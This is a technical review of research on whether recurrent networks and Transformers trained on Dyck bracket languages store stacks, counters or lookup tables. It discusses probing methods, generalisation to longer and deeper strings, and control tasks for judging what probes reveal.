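To see how, give each level of the stack a single bit, 0 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one, and let the memory start with every bit at 0. An opening bracket shifts all the bits one place down and writes its own bit at the top. A closing bracket shifts them all back up. The first bit then always gives the type of the next closing bracket, but nothing marks the bottom of the stack:

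| Prefix | Depth | Stored bits, latest first | Next closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 000 | none |
| `(` | 1 | 000 | `)` |
| `(((` | 3 | 000 | `)` |
| `[` | 1 | 100 | `]` |
| `([` | 2 | 100 | `]` |

The network's memory is the same after `(((` as at the start of the string. This never causes a wrong answer in bracket completion, because the network never has to answer when no brackets are open.

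Sennhauser and Berwick estimate that applying the language's rules to their strings takes at most 50 bits of memory. This scheme uses exactly 50, one for each bracket that can be open at once. Distinguishing every possible stack, including its depth, would take only slightly more, almost 51 bits, but the task doesn't require the network to record the depth.

The same memory would fail at next-character prediction. It would be in the same state after `(` and `((`, and therefore also after `()` and `(()`. But `()` has no open brackets and `(()` has one, so the correct predictions differ.

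The same argument applies to any two prefixes of different depths. If their stacks differ at some level that both have, counting from the top, then closing the brackets above the first such level leaves the two strings needing different closing brackets. Otherwise, closing every bracket in the shallower stack leaves one string with nothing open and the other with at least one bracket open. A network that always predicts correctly must therefore be in different states after the two prefixes, so its state determines the depth. Whether a given probe can read the depth depends on how the network encodes it.

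This explanation for the gap is an inference, since neither study trained networks on both tasks. Sennhauser and Berwick's LSTMs must also have kept more information about depth than the one-bit scheme does, because their probe came within 1.34 levels. A direct test would be to train one network on bracket completion and another on next-character prediction, using the same strings, and apply the same probe to both.

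### What the depth leaves open

A probe can read depth equally well from a counter and from a slot stack, so the score of 100% is not evidence for one over the other.

The network's predictions are more informative here. Starting from the empty string, Bhattamishra and colleagues repeatedly extended every prefix with each symbol that a trained LSTM predicted to be legal, up to a length of 10. This produced all 1,619 Dyck-2 strings of that length or less, and no others. A network that only counted would have generated illegal strings such as `([)]`. Counting separately at odd and even depths would also have failed, since these strings reach depth 5. But there are only 63 possible stacks up to depth 5, few enough for a lookup table.

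Papers sometimes describe a decoded depth as a stack. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* probes Transformers trained on Dyck-1 and the Shuffle languages, with a separate probe for the depth of each bracket type. Each such "stack" amounts to a counter, and the paper takes the high probe accuracy as a strong hint of "counter variables".

Its results also show that probe scores for different languages are hard to compare. Accuracy was higher on the Shuffle languages than on Dyck-1 and rose with the number of bracket types, even though these languages require more counters. The paper attributes this to how often each depth changes. In Dyck-1 the depth changes at every symbol, while in Shuffle-6 the depth of any one type changes on average once every six symbols. A slowly changing quantity is easier to predict, so the higher score does not mean the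 network stores it more accurately.

More recent work probes for stack depth and stack contents separately. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) probes small Transformers for depth, the bracket on top of the stack, and the distance between brackets in the parse tree. It also intervenes on the networks to test what information they use.

### Classifiers trained with the network

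To recover the stack contents, Bhattamishra and colleagues used a different method from their depth probe. They attached ten linear layers to the LSTM's hidden state and trained these layers and the LSTM together, on Dyck-2 strings of 2 to 50 symbols and depths of 1 to 10. Each layer was responsible for one stack position and had to say whether it contained a round bracket, a square bracket or nothing. Since no string went deeper than 10, the ten layers covered the whole stack. The combined loss was

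$$L = L_{\text{NCP}} + \tfrac{1}{20}\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{NCP}}$ is the loss for next-character prediction and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the average cross-entropy of the ten layers.

Bhattamishra and colleagues scored each layer by accuracy, the share of strings on which it was right at every step. This inflates the scores for deep positions, because the right answer is always "nothing" in a string that never gets that deep. They also reported recall, which includes only strings that reach the relevant depth. The layers recovered the stack on new strings of the training lengths and on strings of 52 to 150 symbols, longer than any in training.

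These results show that an LSTM can learn to store ten ordered items in a form that linear layers can read, and can keep them over strings up to three times as long as those in training. An LSTM trained only on next-character prediction may not do the same, because here the auxiliary loss also changed the LSTM's own weights, which trained it to arrange its state so that the ten layers could read it.

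The factor of 1/20 reduces this effect but does not remove it. Many different states can predict the next character equally well, and where $L_{\text{NCP}}$ is the same for all of them, $L_{\text{aux}}$ determines which one the network learns, however small its weight. The optimizer, RMSProp, also divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so the auxiliary loss can still produce steps of normal size once the network predicts characters well and the gradient of $L_{\text{NCP}}$ is small.

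Probing the hidden state makes the problem worse. If an ordinary trained LSTM worked like the one Hewitt and colleagues constructed, whose hidden state contains only the top item, linear layers on its frozen hidden state could not recover any item below the top. Joint training could have made the LSTM put items in its hidden state that it would otherwise have kept in the cell state.

Sennhauser and Berwick's symbol decoder avoids this problem because they froze the LSTM before training the decoder. The decoder was itself an LSTM and could compute a good deal, but it could not recover a random bracket type that the state did not contain. Its error of under 1.8% is therefore better evidence that an LSTM stores the order of open brackets without being trained to expose it, though the result concerns a bracket read only three symbols earlier.

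### When training assigns the slots

*Learning Bounded Context-Free-Grammar via LSTM and the Transformer* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2021) also trained stack classifiers together with the network, but found that LSTMs failed under conditions much like those in which Bhattamishra and colleagues had succeeded. At every step, the networks had to predict the next symbol, the state of the matching pushdown automaton, and the item at each stack position, with equal weight on the three losses. The paper calls this oracle training because the automaton's state and full stack are given to the network as targets.

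Shi and colleagues compared two ways of connecting the classifiers to the hidden state. In "forced decomposition", they cut the hidden state into separate segments, one for the automaton's state and one for each stack position. Each stack classifier read only its own segment, and all of them shared weights, so a given bracket needed the same code at every position. In "latent decomposition", each position had its own classifier, which read the whole hidden state, so the network could arrange the stack in any way.

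These experiments used Dyck-(k,m) languages with 3 to 20 bracket types and maximum depths of 2 to 40, with 50,000 training strings for each language. The hidden state was large enough to give every possible symbol its own unit at every stack position. With forced decomposition, the LSTM predicted the stack about as well as the Transformer. With latent decomposition, the LSTM's stack predictions became much worse, while the Transformer's hardly changed. In a t-SNE plot for three bracket types and depth 5, the hidden states of the LSTM with forced decomposition tended to form separate clusters for different stacks, but with latent decomposition, many of the LSTM's clusters mixed several stacks.

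Neither using larger networks with four layers nor adjusting the weights of the three losses during training solved the problem. Shi and colleagues conclude that the LSTM cannot separate the stack items in its hidden state without explicit supervision.

The failure must come from training, because the architecture can represent the solution. A classifier that reads the whole hidden state can ignore all but one segment, so every arrangement available under forced decomposition is also available under latent decomposition. Training the LSTM did not produce such an arrangement, even though the loss directly rewarded it.

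Latent decomposition closely resembles the method of Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose ten linear layers also took the whole hidden state as input. Several differences could explain why theirs worked. They used only two bracket types and a depth of at most 10, and they searched many combinations of settings, while Shi and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. Shi and colleagues also used small networks with sigmoid units as classifiers instead of linear layers, but these worked well with the Transformer, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The two results suggest that joint training can produce a readable stack in an LSTM but does not do so reliably.

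In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues separated the stack's readability from the quality of the predictions. They used commands from SCAN, a dataset of simple instructions such as "jump left and turn opposite left". The stack here belongs to a parser that reads words one at a time and replaces completed phrases with grammatical labels. The table gives the accuracy of the stack predictions for the LSTM and for a Transformer that also sees only the words read so far.

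| Network | Forced decomposition | Latent decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91.30% | 16.61% |
| LSTM, hidden state four times larger | 91.30% | 35.00% |
| Transformer | 91.02% | 76.61% |
| Transformer, hidden state four times larger | 91.30% | 90.56% |

The smaller LSTM had a perplexity of 2.705 in both conditions. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so the network predicted words equally well whether the classifiers could read 91% of the stack or 17%. The information may have been present in a form that the classifiers could not read. Alternatively, the task may hardly require a stack, since the grammar of these commands has no recursion and generates finitely many sentences.

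Shi and colleagues also trained networks to accept or reject whole strings, once from random weights and once after oracle training. The LSTM generally did better after oracle training, especially on the Dyck languages. This suggests that it had not already learned to arrange its state the same way on its own, though the extra training may have helped for other reasons.

### Stack items in frozen networks

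In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) decoded stack items from networks with frozen weights. They had trained several kinds of network on 10,000 Dyck-(30,5) strings of at most 40 symbols. The task was a version of bracket completion. After each symbol, the network had to name the closing bracket for the top of the stack, or give a star if the stack was empty.

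They then built a linear probe with a separate output for each stack position, counting from the top. They trained it on states recorded on strings of 10 to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 2,560 symbols. To see how long the network retains each bracket, they grouped the results by the number of steps since the network read it. Random guessing among the 30 bracket types would be right about 3% of the time.

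Takashiro and colleagues designed a recurrent network that updates its state five times for each symbol, using the same weights each time. The probe could read all five stack positions from this network. From the LSTM, Mamba-2 and Transformer baselines, it mostly recovered only the top item or lost items as they grew older. The LSTM had 37.1 million parameters, compared with 1.41 million in the new network, so its weaker result was not due to a lack of capacity.

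The top item is the least informative of the five because it determines the correct answer at the current step. The network's output layer already has to use it, so a probe that recovers it adds little to what the network's accuracy shows. The lower items become relevant only when the brackets above them close.

The baselines' poor probe results come from test strings 64 times as long as the longest training strings. These networks' accuracy on the task itself fell soon after the strings exceeded the training range. A probe cannot recover an item that the network has lost, so the results do not show how well the LSTM stored the lower items on strings of up to 40 symbols.

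Takashiro and colleagues also ran a test that kept the strings short but raised the maximum depth from 5 to 10. They left the networks unchanged and trained new probes to cover the additional stack positions. The new network again did substantially better than the baselines. Because the probes were trained on the deeper strings, this test measures whether the network's state still distinguishes the extra items, not whether its output layer, which was trained only to depth 5, can use them.

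Takashiro and colleagues plotted an energy-like quantity, a single number computed from the state, for each of the new network's two layers. In the second layer, it followed the depth and hardly responded to bracket type. The linear probes recovered the types of all five open brackets, but someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network was only counting.

### What ordered contents can establish

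If a probe recovers every open bracket in order, the network's state must distinguish different orders, at least at the depths tested. Depth or one count per type would not be enough, since both are the same after `([` and `[(`. The network could still be using a stack with a slot for each level, a stack encoded in the digits of one number, or a lookup table with a separate state for each possible stack.

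A linear probe can help to show whether a network stores its stack as one number. In such a stack, the leading digit gives the type of the top bracket, so a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to read it. The second digit is harder to read because the possible values fall into four groups, which from smallest to largest have a round, square, round and square bracket in second place. No single threshold separates the round brackets from the square ones. A linear probe that recovers all the items from a network's state is therefore evidence against this kind of storage.

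A test can rule out a lookup table only if it includes stacks that did not occur in training. With 30 bracket types and a maximum depth of 5, there are 25,137,931 possible stacks. The training strings of Takashiro and colleagues contain at most 400,000 symbols, so they could cover at most about 1.6% of these stacks. A lookup table would have failed on most of the rest. The new network's results therefore suggest that its state encodes each level separately, as a stack of slots does.

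The evidence is weaker for the Dyck-2 networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, there are only 2,047 possible stacks, and the many short ones must have recurred often in the 10,000 training strings. Their ten layers could have read the right items from a lookup table for any stack that appeared in training. The longer test strings do not rule this out, because they had the same depth limit and so added no new possible stacks.

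## Do the networks still succeed on longer and deeper strings?

A network that applies the rule for nesting should still succeed on strings longer or deeper than those it was trained on, while one that relies on a bounded shortcut, such as a lookup table, should fail. Success on such strings is therefore good evidence that the network applies the rule. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network that applies the rule also fails once the stack exceeds its memory.

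A test string can be longer or deeper than the training strings, and these are different challenges for a network. A thousand repetitions of `()` never have more than one bracket open, whereas 20 opening brackets in a row require the network to keep track of 20 open brackets. But El-Naggar and colleagues measured random Dyck-1 strings and found that longer ones tend to be deeper. Several Dyck-2 studies use the same grammar with a second bracket type, which doesn't affect depth, so the same should be true of their strings. A network that fails on longer random strings may therefore be failing because of their depth, so researchers have to vary length and depth separately.

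### The last bracket

Some tasks never require a stack, however long or deep the strings are. Skachkova, Trost and Klakow (2018) had LSTMs and GRUs supply only the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string, and the networks were right almost every time. One bit is enough for this task, as described earlier, and counting also solves it. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, point out that a network can count the opening and closing brackets of each type and choose the type whose counts differ. For the string `([]`, the counts are:

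| Type | Opened | Closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| round | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| square | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is `)`. The method works for every string because exactly one bracket is still open when the last one is due.

Yu, Vu and Kuhn (2019) describe another solution in *Learning the Dyck Language with Attention-based Seq2Seq Models*. The network counts the depth and, whenever no bracket is open, stores the type of the next opening bracket. For `[]([]`, it stores `[`, then replaces it with `(`, and so outputs `)`.

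Neither method works in the middle of a string. After `([`, the next closing bracket must be `]`. Counting can't determine this because both types have one unclosed bracket, and the second method gives the wrong type because it stores `(`. A network trained to predict only the last bracket never has to make a prediction at such a point, so even very deep test strings would not reveal the problem.

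In their study of dynamic counting, Suzgun and colleagues trained an LSTM with four units on the same task. It learned within a couple of passes through the training data and made no mistakes on the training or test strings. Its cell states suggested "some complex form of counting". But LSTMs of this size failed badly when they had to predict the legal symbols at every step of a Dyck-2 string.

### Did the networks learn Dyck-2 at all?

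On that harder task, the best of ten LSTMs got 48.24% of new strings right at the training lengths of 2 to 50 symbols, and the best score at 52 to 100 symbols was 1.46%. The medians were 31.29% and 0.20%. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that the LSTMs had not found a stack-based strategy. However, the median accuracy on the training strings was only 35.82%, so most of these networks had not learned the task. Their scores on longer strings are therefore weak evidence of how an LSTM that had learned it would generalise.

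The study of memory-augmented networks showed that the data were sufficient for a network with a built-in stack. In one design, the Stack-RNN, a simple recurrent network assigns a weight $a_t$ to pushing and $1 - a_t$ to popping at each symbol. The item at each position below the top then becomes a mixture of the two results:

$$s_t^{(i)} = a_t\,s_{t-1}^{(i-1)} + (1 - a_t)\,s_{t-1}^{(i+1)}$$

When $a_t$ is near 1, every item moves down one place, and when it is near 0, every item moves up. Because the mixture changes smoothly with $a_t$, gradient descent can train the network to operate the stack. Suzgun and colleagues trained Stack-RNNs and LSTMs with 8 units for three passes through 5,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. In each of ten runs, the basic Stack-RNN got at least 99.96% of strings of 52 to 100 symbols right. No LSTM got more than 4.10% of these longer strings right, or more than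 62.80% of its training strings.

In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues obtained very different results with ordinary LSTMs. Their LSTMs got every step right on an average of 99.5% of unrestricted Dyck-2 strings at the training lengths of 2 to 50 symbols, and on 75.1% at 52 to 100 symbols. If errors were independent, 75.1% would correspond to about 99.6% accuracy per step on a 76-symbol string.

They suggest that the conflict with the earlier studies may come from tuning. They tried many combinations of settings and averaged the results of the five best. They also trained for longer, with up to 100 passes through 10,000 strings, or up to a million string presentations, compared with 15,000 in the memory-augmented study. They report that LSTMs with only 8 units did well at the training lengths.

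Tuning is a plausible explanation, since the earlier LSTMs had failed on their own training strings. But the studies also differ in network size, optimiser and how they select the networks they report, and Bhattamishra and colleagues did not test these factors one at a time. Their result does show that the failures at 2 to 50 symbols were not a limit of the LSTM itself. Tuning did not, however, remove the drop from 99.5% to 75.1% on longer strings.

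### Longer strings, same depth

To find out whether length or depth caused that drop, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained more LSTMs on strings of 2 to 50 symbols whose depth never exceeded 10, then tested them on longer strings with the same depth limit. The table compares these results with those of the LSTMs trained and tested without a depth limit.

| Language | 52–100 symbols, any depth | 52–100 symbols, depth ≤ 10 | 102–150 symbols, depth ≤ 10 |
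|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 75.1% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Dyck-3 | 54.0% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| Dyck-4 | 50.7% | 95.1% | 87.0% |

On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the depth limit removes nearly all the errors on Dyck-2 and most of those on the other two languages, so depth was evidently the main difficulty. This was expected, because a stack stored as one number needs more digits as it gets deeper but not as the string gets longer.

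Length still has some effect. If the chance of an error at each symbol were constant, an accuracy of 99.6% on 76-symbol strings would imply about 99.3% on 126-symbol strings, but the LSTMs scored only 96.0% in that range. Their states may have drifted, or the longer strings may have spent more time close to the depth limit. The scores may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers stopped training early if a network reached 99% on all the test sets, including the longer strings.

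The Dyck-4 results are also evidence that the networks don't rely on a lookup table. Four bracket types and a maximum depth of 10 allow 1,398,101 possible stacks. The training strings cover at most 36% of these, and the real share must be much smaller because shallow stacks recur often.

In *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?* (2018), Bernardy had already tested networks on longer strings without adding depth. He used five bracket types and trained on about 102,000 strings of at most 10 symbols, which limited their depth to 5. He made the test strings by joining two 8-symbol strings and enclosing some of the results in another pair of brackets. The test strings therefore had up to 18 symbols but were still at most 5 levels deep. He measured how often the networks predicted the correct type for each closing bracket, which guessing would get right about 20% of the time.

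The LSTM was almost perfect up to the tenth symbol and never fell below 88% after that. The GRU did slightly better than the LSTM up to position 14, then dropped sharply, and on the last bracket it was hardly better than guessing.

These tests use strings at most three times the training length. The LSTM in the experiment by Takashiro and colleagues failed early, which showed that a depth limit does not guarantee that an LSTM will handle strings of any length.

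### Deeper strings

Bhattamishra and colleagues also raised the depth while keeping lengths between 2 and 100. They trained on strings of depth 15 or less and tested on five sets with depths from 16 to 20. Accuracy fell gradually with each extra level on Dyck-2, Dyck-3 and Dyck-4. Transformers also got worse, but less than LSTMs did.

A stack with exactly 15 slots would fail on every string of depth 16, so at least some of the trained LSTMs must have had room for more. The reported scores are averages over five settings, so the gradual decline could also come from five networks that each failed abruptly at a different depth.

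This test also did not isolate depth completely. A string of depth 20 has at least 40 symbols, so the deeper test sets contain no short strings. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* how this kind of confounding can mislead. They trained LSTMs and Transformers on languages of finite automata and measured how performance depends on the number of times a chosen feature occurs in the training data. Adjusting the automaton's probabilities to change this number also changed other properties, such as string length, so they developed a way to sample data with an exact number of occurrences without changing the probabilities. The two approaches gave different estimates of how easy the feature was to learn, and in one set of experiments the trend reversed. A similar test for brackets would compare deep and shallow strings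 of the same length.

Bernardy tested depth by placing five random opening brackets before a string of 10 symbols and the matching closing brackets after it. The resulting 20-symbol strings reached depths of 6 to 10, compared with at most 5 in training. An LSTM with 40 units was least accurate, at around 60%, shortly after the inner string ended, when it had to start closing the five outer brackets. Its accuracy then rose to nearly 90% towards the end of the string. An LSTM with 160 units showed the same dip. These results may also somewhat overstate the networks' accuracy, because he kept the version of each network that did best on the test data.

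Oddly, the network did best on the brackets it had held the longest. Bernardy suggests that it learned to treat the outermost pair specially, by remembering the first symbol of the string and counting depth to tell when the last bracket is due. This is almost the same as the second solution to the last-bracket task. In the simple network that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand, by contrast, an overfull stack loses its oldest bracket first.

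Yu and colleagues tested networks at up to three times the training depth. They used one million prefixes of Dyck-2 strings, up to 100 symbols long, and bidirectional LSTMs with 50 units. The network had to output the next closing bracket, or a special symbol if no bracket was open. They did not score the easy cases in which the last symbol was an opening bracket.

When the training and test strings covered the same depths, an LSTM trained to answer only at the end of each prefix was right 96.4% of the time, and one trained to answer after every symbol was right 98.7% of the time. New networks of both kinds, trained only on strings whose greatest depth was less than a third of the maximum in the data, made many more errors on the deeper strings.

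The networks made more errors even at shallow positions if the string had gone too deep earlier. A bounded stack that loses its oldest brackets when it overflows could fail in the same way, because those brackets are still missing after the string returns to a shallow depth.

A network can also predict the next closing bracket correctly but fail to produce the rest. Yu and colleagues trained a network to generate the whole sequence of closing brackets. At depths seen in training, it got the first bracket right 96.3% of the time but the whole sequence only 82.1% of the time. They then added an attention mechanism, which lets the network use a separate vector for each symbol it has read instead of depending on a fixed-size state. This raised the scores to 99.9% and 97.8%.

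On deeper strings, the network with attention still predicted the first bracket well, but its accuracy on whole sequences fell sharply. In one example, a network trained to depth 10 had to close 20 brackets. It closed the first nine correctly, then its attention jumped to the beginning of the string and the network stopped. A test that scored only the next bracket would not have detected this failure.

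### Gaps within the training range

A network that has learned the rule perfectly will still fail on deeper strings if its memory is too small, so failure on those strings doesn't rule out that it learned the rule. A better test leaves some cases out of training that are within the range the network can already handle. If a network uses a stack and can remember a bracket over 10 symbols and over 14, it would also be able to remember one over 12.

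Sennhauser and Berwick ran such tests with LSTMs trained on bracket completion. They selected training examples either by distance, the number of symbols between the required closing bracket and its partner, or by embedded depth, which is how deeply brackets are nested within that stretch. After `[[[[()`, for example, four brackets are open, but the bracket that must close next encloses only a single pair. The selection followed one of three schemes:

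| Scheme | Distances in training | Embedded depths in training |
|---|---|---|
| regular interpolation | 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on | odd values |
| random interpolation | a random half of all values | a random half of all values |
| extrapolation | below 11 | below 13 |

Under regular interpolation, an LSTM with 10 units made on average 5.4 times as many errors on distances missing from its training data as on those it had seen, and 5.9 times as many on missing embedded depths. Under random interpolation and extrapolation, it did much worse or did not generalise at all. Across 100 training runs with different initial weights, even the best accuracy on missing cases was lower than almost all the accuracies on familiar ones.

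The network could still be accurate despite these ratios. If its error rate on familiar distances were 2%, for instance, 5.4 times as many errors would still leave it right 89% of the time. The failure under extrapolation is also weaker evidence than it seems. If every training answer depends on a bracket at most ten or so symbols back, a network can succeed by storing only the most recent symbols, and training does not reward it for storing anything longer.

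The interpolation results are harder to reconcile with a stack. The networks could have failed on the distances between 2, 6, 10 and 14 because they exploited the regular spacing, but they generalised even less well with the random selection, which had no such pattern. Larger networks did not help. Their error under interpolation was 8.1 to 14.3 times as high on missing cases as on familiar ones, while the smallest networks did not learn the task at all.

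The number of units these networks needed grew exponentially with distance and depth. Such growth is typical of a lookup table, because the number of possible stacks doubles with each level. But the networks must have used their units more efficiently than a table with one unit for each stack, which would need 63 units for depth 5. The LSTM with 50 units rarely made a mistake on strings that often went deeper. Training may account for part of the growth, since deeply nested pairs are rarer than shallow ones in random strings and so contribute less to the loss. A small network can therefore reach a low average error while getting many of the deep pairs wrong.

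### No rule, or too little memory?

Sennhauser and Berwick conclude from these failures that the LSTM learned only a statistical approximation. They argue that a network with the right rules would have generalised. Yu and colleagues also conclude that recurrent networks cannot truly model context-free grammars, though they found a smaller gap between familiar and new cases.

The argument leaves out the possibility that a network applies the right rule but runs out of memory, as people do. Bernardy cites the linguist Fred Karlsson, who found that deep recursion does not occur in practice in natural language and attributed the limit to human working memory. Bernardy suggests that the LSTM, with its finite memory, models human ability better than a machine with an explicit stack does, although he does not claim that LSTMs and people work alike internally. Bhattamishra and colleagues make the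 related point that if nesting in real text has a limited depth, an LSTM can handle it well even though it fails on deep Dyck strings.

The two explanations predict different patterns of error:

| Test | Rule with too little memory | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| longer strings, same depth | little change | more errors as strings differ more from the training set |
| depths missing from within the training range | no change | more errors at the missing depths |
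| deeper strings | errors once the stack exceeds the memory | errors as soon as stacks are unfamiliar |
| larger networks | depth grows in proportion to size | each extra level needs many more units |

The results on longer strings favour a rule with limited memory, at least up to three times the training length, but the missing depths and the exponential growth favour the view that there is no rule. Tests on deeper strings distinguish the two explanations least, because both predict failure. The gradual decline past depth 15 could reflect either a memory with some spare capacity or an approximation that gets worse as strings become less familiar.

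Changing the statistics of the test strings is another way to check whether a network has learned a statistical approximation. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings from a grammar that nests with probability 0.5 and places strings side by side with probability 0.25. They then tested the LSTMs on strings of the same lengths from two other grammars, one with nesting probability 0.4 and side-by-side probability 0.35, and the other with 0.6 and 0.15. Accuracy on Dyck-2 was 99.6% and 99.1%, compared with 99.5% for the original grammar. The LSTMs' accuracy therefore did not depend closely on how often the training strings were nested.

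Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether a network discards closed brackets. The beginnings `[<<[` and `[<<[<<[]>>` have the same open brackets, so a network with an exact stack would be in the same state after both. For the LSTMs that named the next bracket, the distance between two such states hardly depended on the number of open brackets but grew with the nesting depth of the closed part, so the closed brackets had left a trace. This doesn't prove that the trace caused errors, but the same networks also made more errors when the bracket to be closed enclosed deeper nesting. A memory that is merely too small would not explain this, because closed brackets should take up no space in it.

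It is also unclear in what sense the memory is too small. Sennhauser and Berwick consider 50 bits sufficient for their strings, and 50 units can in principle hold far more than that. The limited-memory view can therefore be right only if a trained LSTM can use just a small part of its capacity. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider this possible, and name limited precision and an unstable encoding of the stack as potential causes.

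Bernardy built a recurrent unit with an explicit stack that can be enlarged after training, because the number of weights does not depend on the stack's size. Enlarging the stack adds memory without changing the rule, much as someone who loses track of ten nested brackets can still match them with pen and paper. With room for 10 items, the unit made no errors on the strings with five extra levels. An LSTM cannot be extended in this way, because every added unit brings untrained weights.

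The best evidence for each explanation comes from different networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues tuned their LSTMs extensively but trained them on every depth in the training range. Sennhauser and Berwick left out some intermediate depths, but they trained on bracket completion and searched less widely for good settings. Training LSTMs on next-character prediction with Bhattamishra and colleagues' 2020 settings, but without some intermediate depths, would show whether the failure to interpolate persists with better training.

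## Does the network use the depth that a probe reads?

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a probe on an LSTM's cell state, and it gave the right depth at every step of every new Dyck-2 string. This shows that the depth is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the state. The LSTM uses the depth if changing it, and nothing else in the state, would change the network's later predictions to match. The probe did not test this because it only observes the state.

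A probe can perfectly decode a quantity that the network never uses. Suppose an LSTM solves Shuffle-2 with one counter for round brackets and another for square ones. A linear probe for the total depth would always be right, because the total is the sum of the two counters. But the network only has to compare each counter with zero, and it never uses the sum.

### Depth without a count

A powerful probe may compute the depth itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a state preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe can learn any task from it. For example, if a network stores its stack in one number, with a digit for each open bracket, a probe with enough hidden units could learn to count the digits over a limited range, even if the network never counts them.

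An untrained network may also carry some information about depth. Suppose small random weights leave an LSTM's gates close to one half, and the candidate for one entry of the cell state is slightly positive for `(` and slightly negative for `)`. Each symbol then moves that entry up or down a little, and its contribution halves at every later step. If opening and closing brackets came in random order, the best linear estimate of depth from this entry would account for about 30% of the variance in depth after 10 symbols and 6% after 50. A more powerful probe could do better, because each sequence of brackets leaves a different value in the entry, like the digits of a binary number, until the differences become too small for the number format to represent.

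Depth is also related to position. The strings that Sennhauser and Berwick used all have 100 symbols, so the depth is always 1 after the first symbol and after the 99th, and it can only be 0 or 2 after the 98th. In between, it tends to rise early and has to fall at the end. A probe could therefore guess the depth fairly well from a network that counted symbols instead of brackets. Suzgun and colleagues found units that count symbols in some of their LSTMs. A state that recorded only position might explain the rough depth readings from Sennhauser and Berwick's network with 2 hidden units.

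### Control tasks and baselines

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the states of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs that read text in both directions. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might be labelled a preposition everywhere it occurred. Because ELMo cannot have learned these labels, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

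| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The largest probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise far more. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably increase selectivity.

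Hewitt and Liang also ran their linear probe on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers. Its selectivity was lower, at 20.6 points against 26.0 and 31.4, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained network. An accuracy of 96% is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that training taught the network grammar.

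This recipe needs changes for brackets. Dyck-2 has only four symbols, so if each symbol had a random depth as its label, any probe that could identify the last symbol would solve the control task. Even a perfect depth probe would then have a selectivity of about zero.

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, randomised the depth labels of individual states instead. No probe can predict such labels on new strings, so this control measures how well a probe does by guessing, not whether the probe can compute depth itself. Hewitt and Liang assigned labels by word so that the task would have a structure a probe could learn.

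The guess may also have been poor. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) reports a selectivity of 85.8 points for Tiwari and colleagues' linear probe on one bracket type in Shuffle-6, so the control accuracy was at most 14.2%. The strings had at most 50 symbols shared among six bracket types, which keeps the depth of any one type low. Always guessing the most common depth would probably have scored well above 14.2%.

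A more suitable control for brackets is to shuffle the true depths among all the states recorded at the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method for probes on large language models, where the labels also varied with position. A probe trained on the shuffled bracket depths could learn only how deep the strings usually are at each position, so any advantage of a probe trained on the true depths would come from depth information that position does not supply.

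Another control in the same paper gives all states at a position the same random label. Some LSTMs count symbols, so even a weak probe could do well on this control by reading the count from the state. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection to control tasks in general. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points less than on the real one, although other tests had suggested that the method was highly selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a state can't contain the information needed for random labels.

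For a probe that predicts depth as a number, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a measure based on errors:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the probe}}{\text{error of the control probe}}$$

Sennhauser and Berwick's average error of 1.34 levels is hard to interpret without comparing it to the error of a control probe given only the position. It would be a 55% reduction in error if the control were off by 3 levels, but only an 11% reduction if the control were off by 1.5.

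| Possible source of the decoded depth | Check | Result that would confirm the worry |
|---|---|---|
| the probe's own computation | control task | the probe does nearly as well on the control task |
| any recurrent network, trained or not | the same probe on an untrained LSTM | the accuracy is about the same |
| position in the string | comparison of states at the same position | the probe does no better than guessing the usual depth there |

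Neither LSTM study reports any of these checks. Sennhauser and Berwick compared their depth probe only with a baseline that always predicts the mean depth, regardless of position. Bhattamishra and colleagues give no baseline.

Position cannot explain the probe's perfect score in the 2020 study, because `(((` and `()(` have the same length but different depths. The probe also cannot have memorised the depth of each stack separately, because it succeeded on new strings and deep stacks rarely recur. An untrained LSTM would probably have scored much lower, though the study did not measure this.

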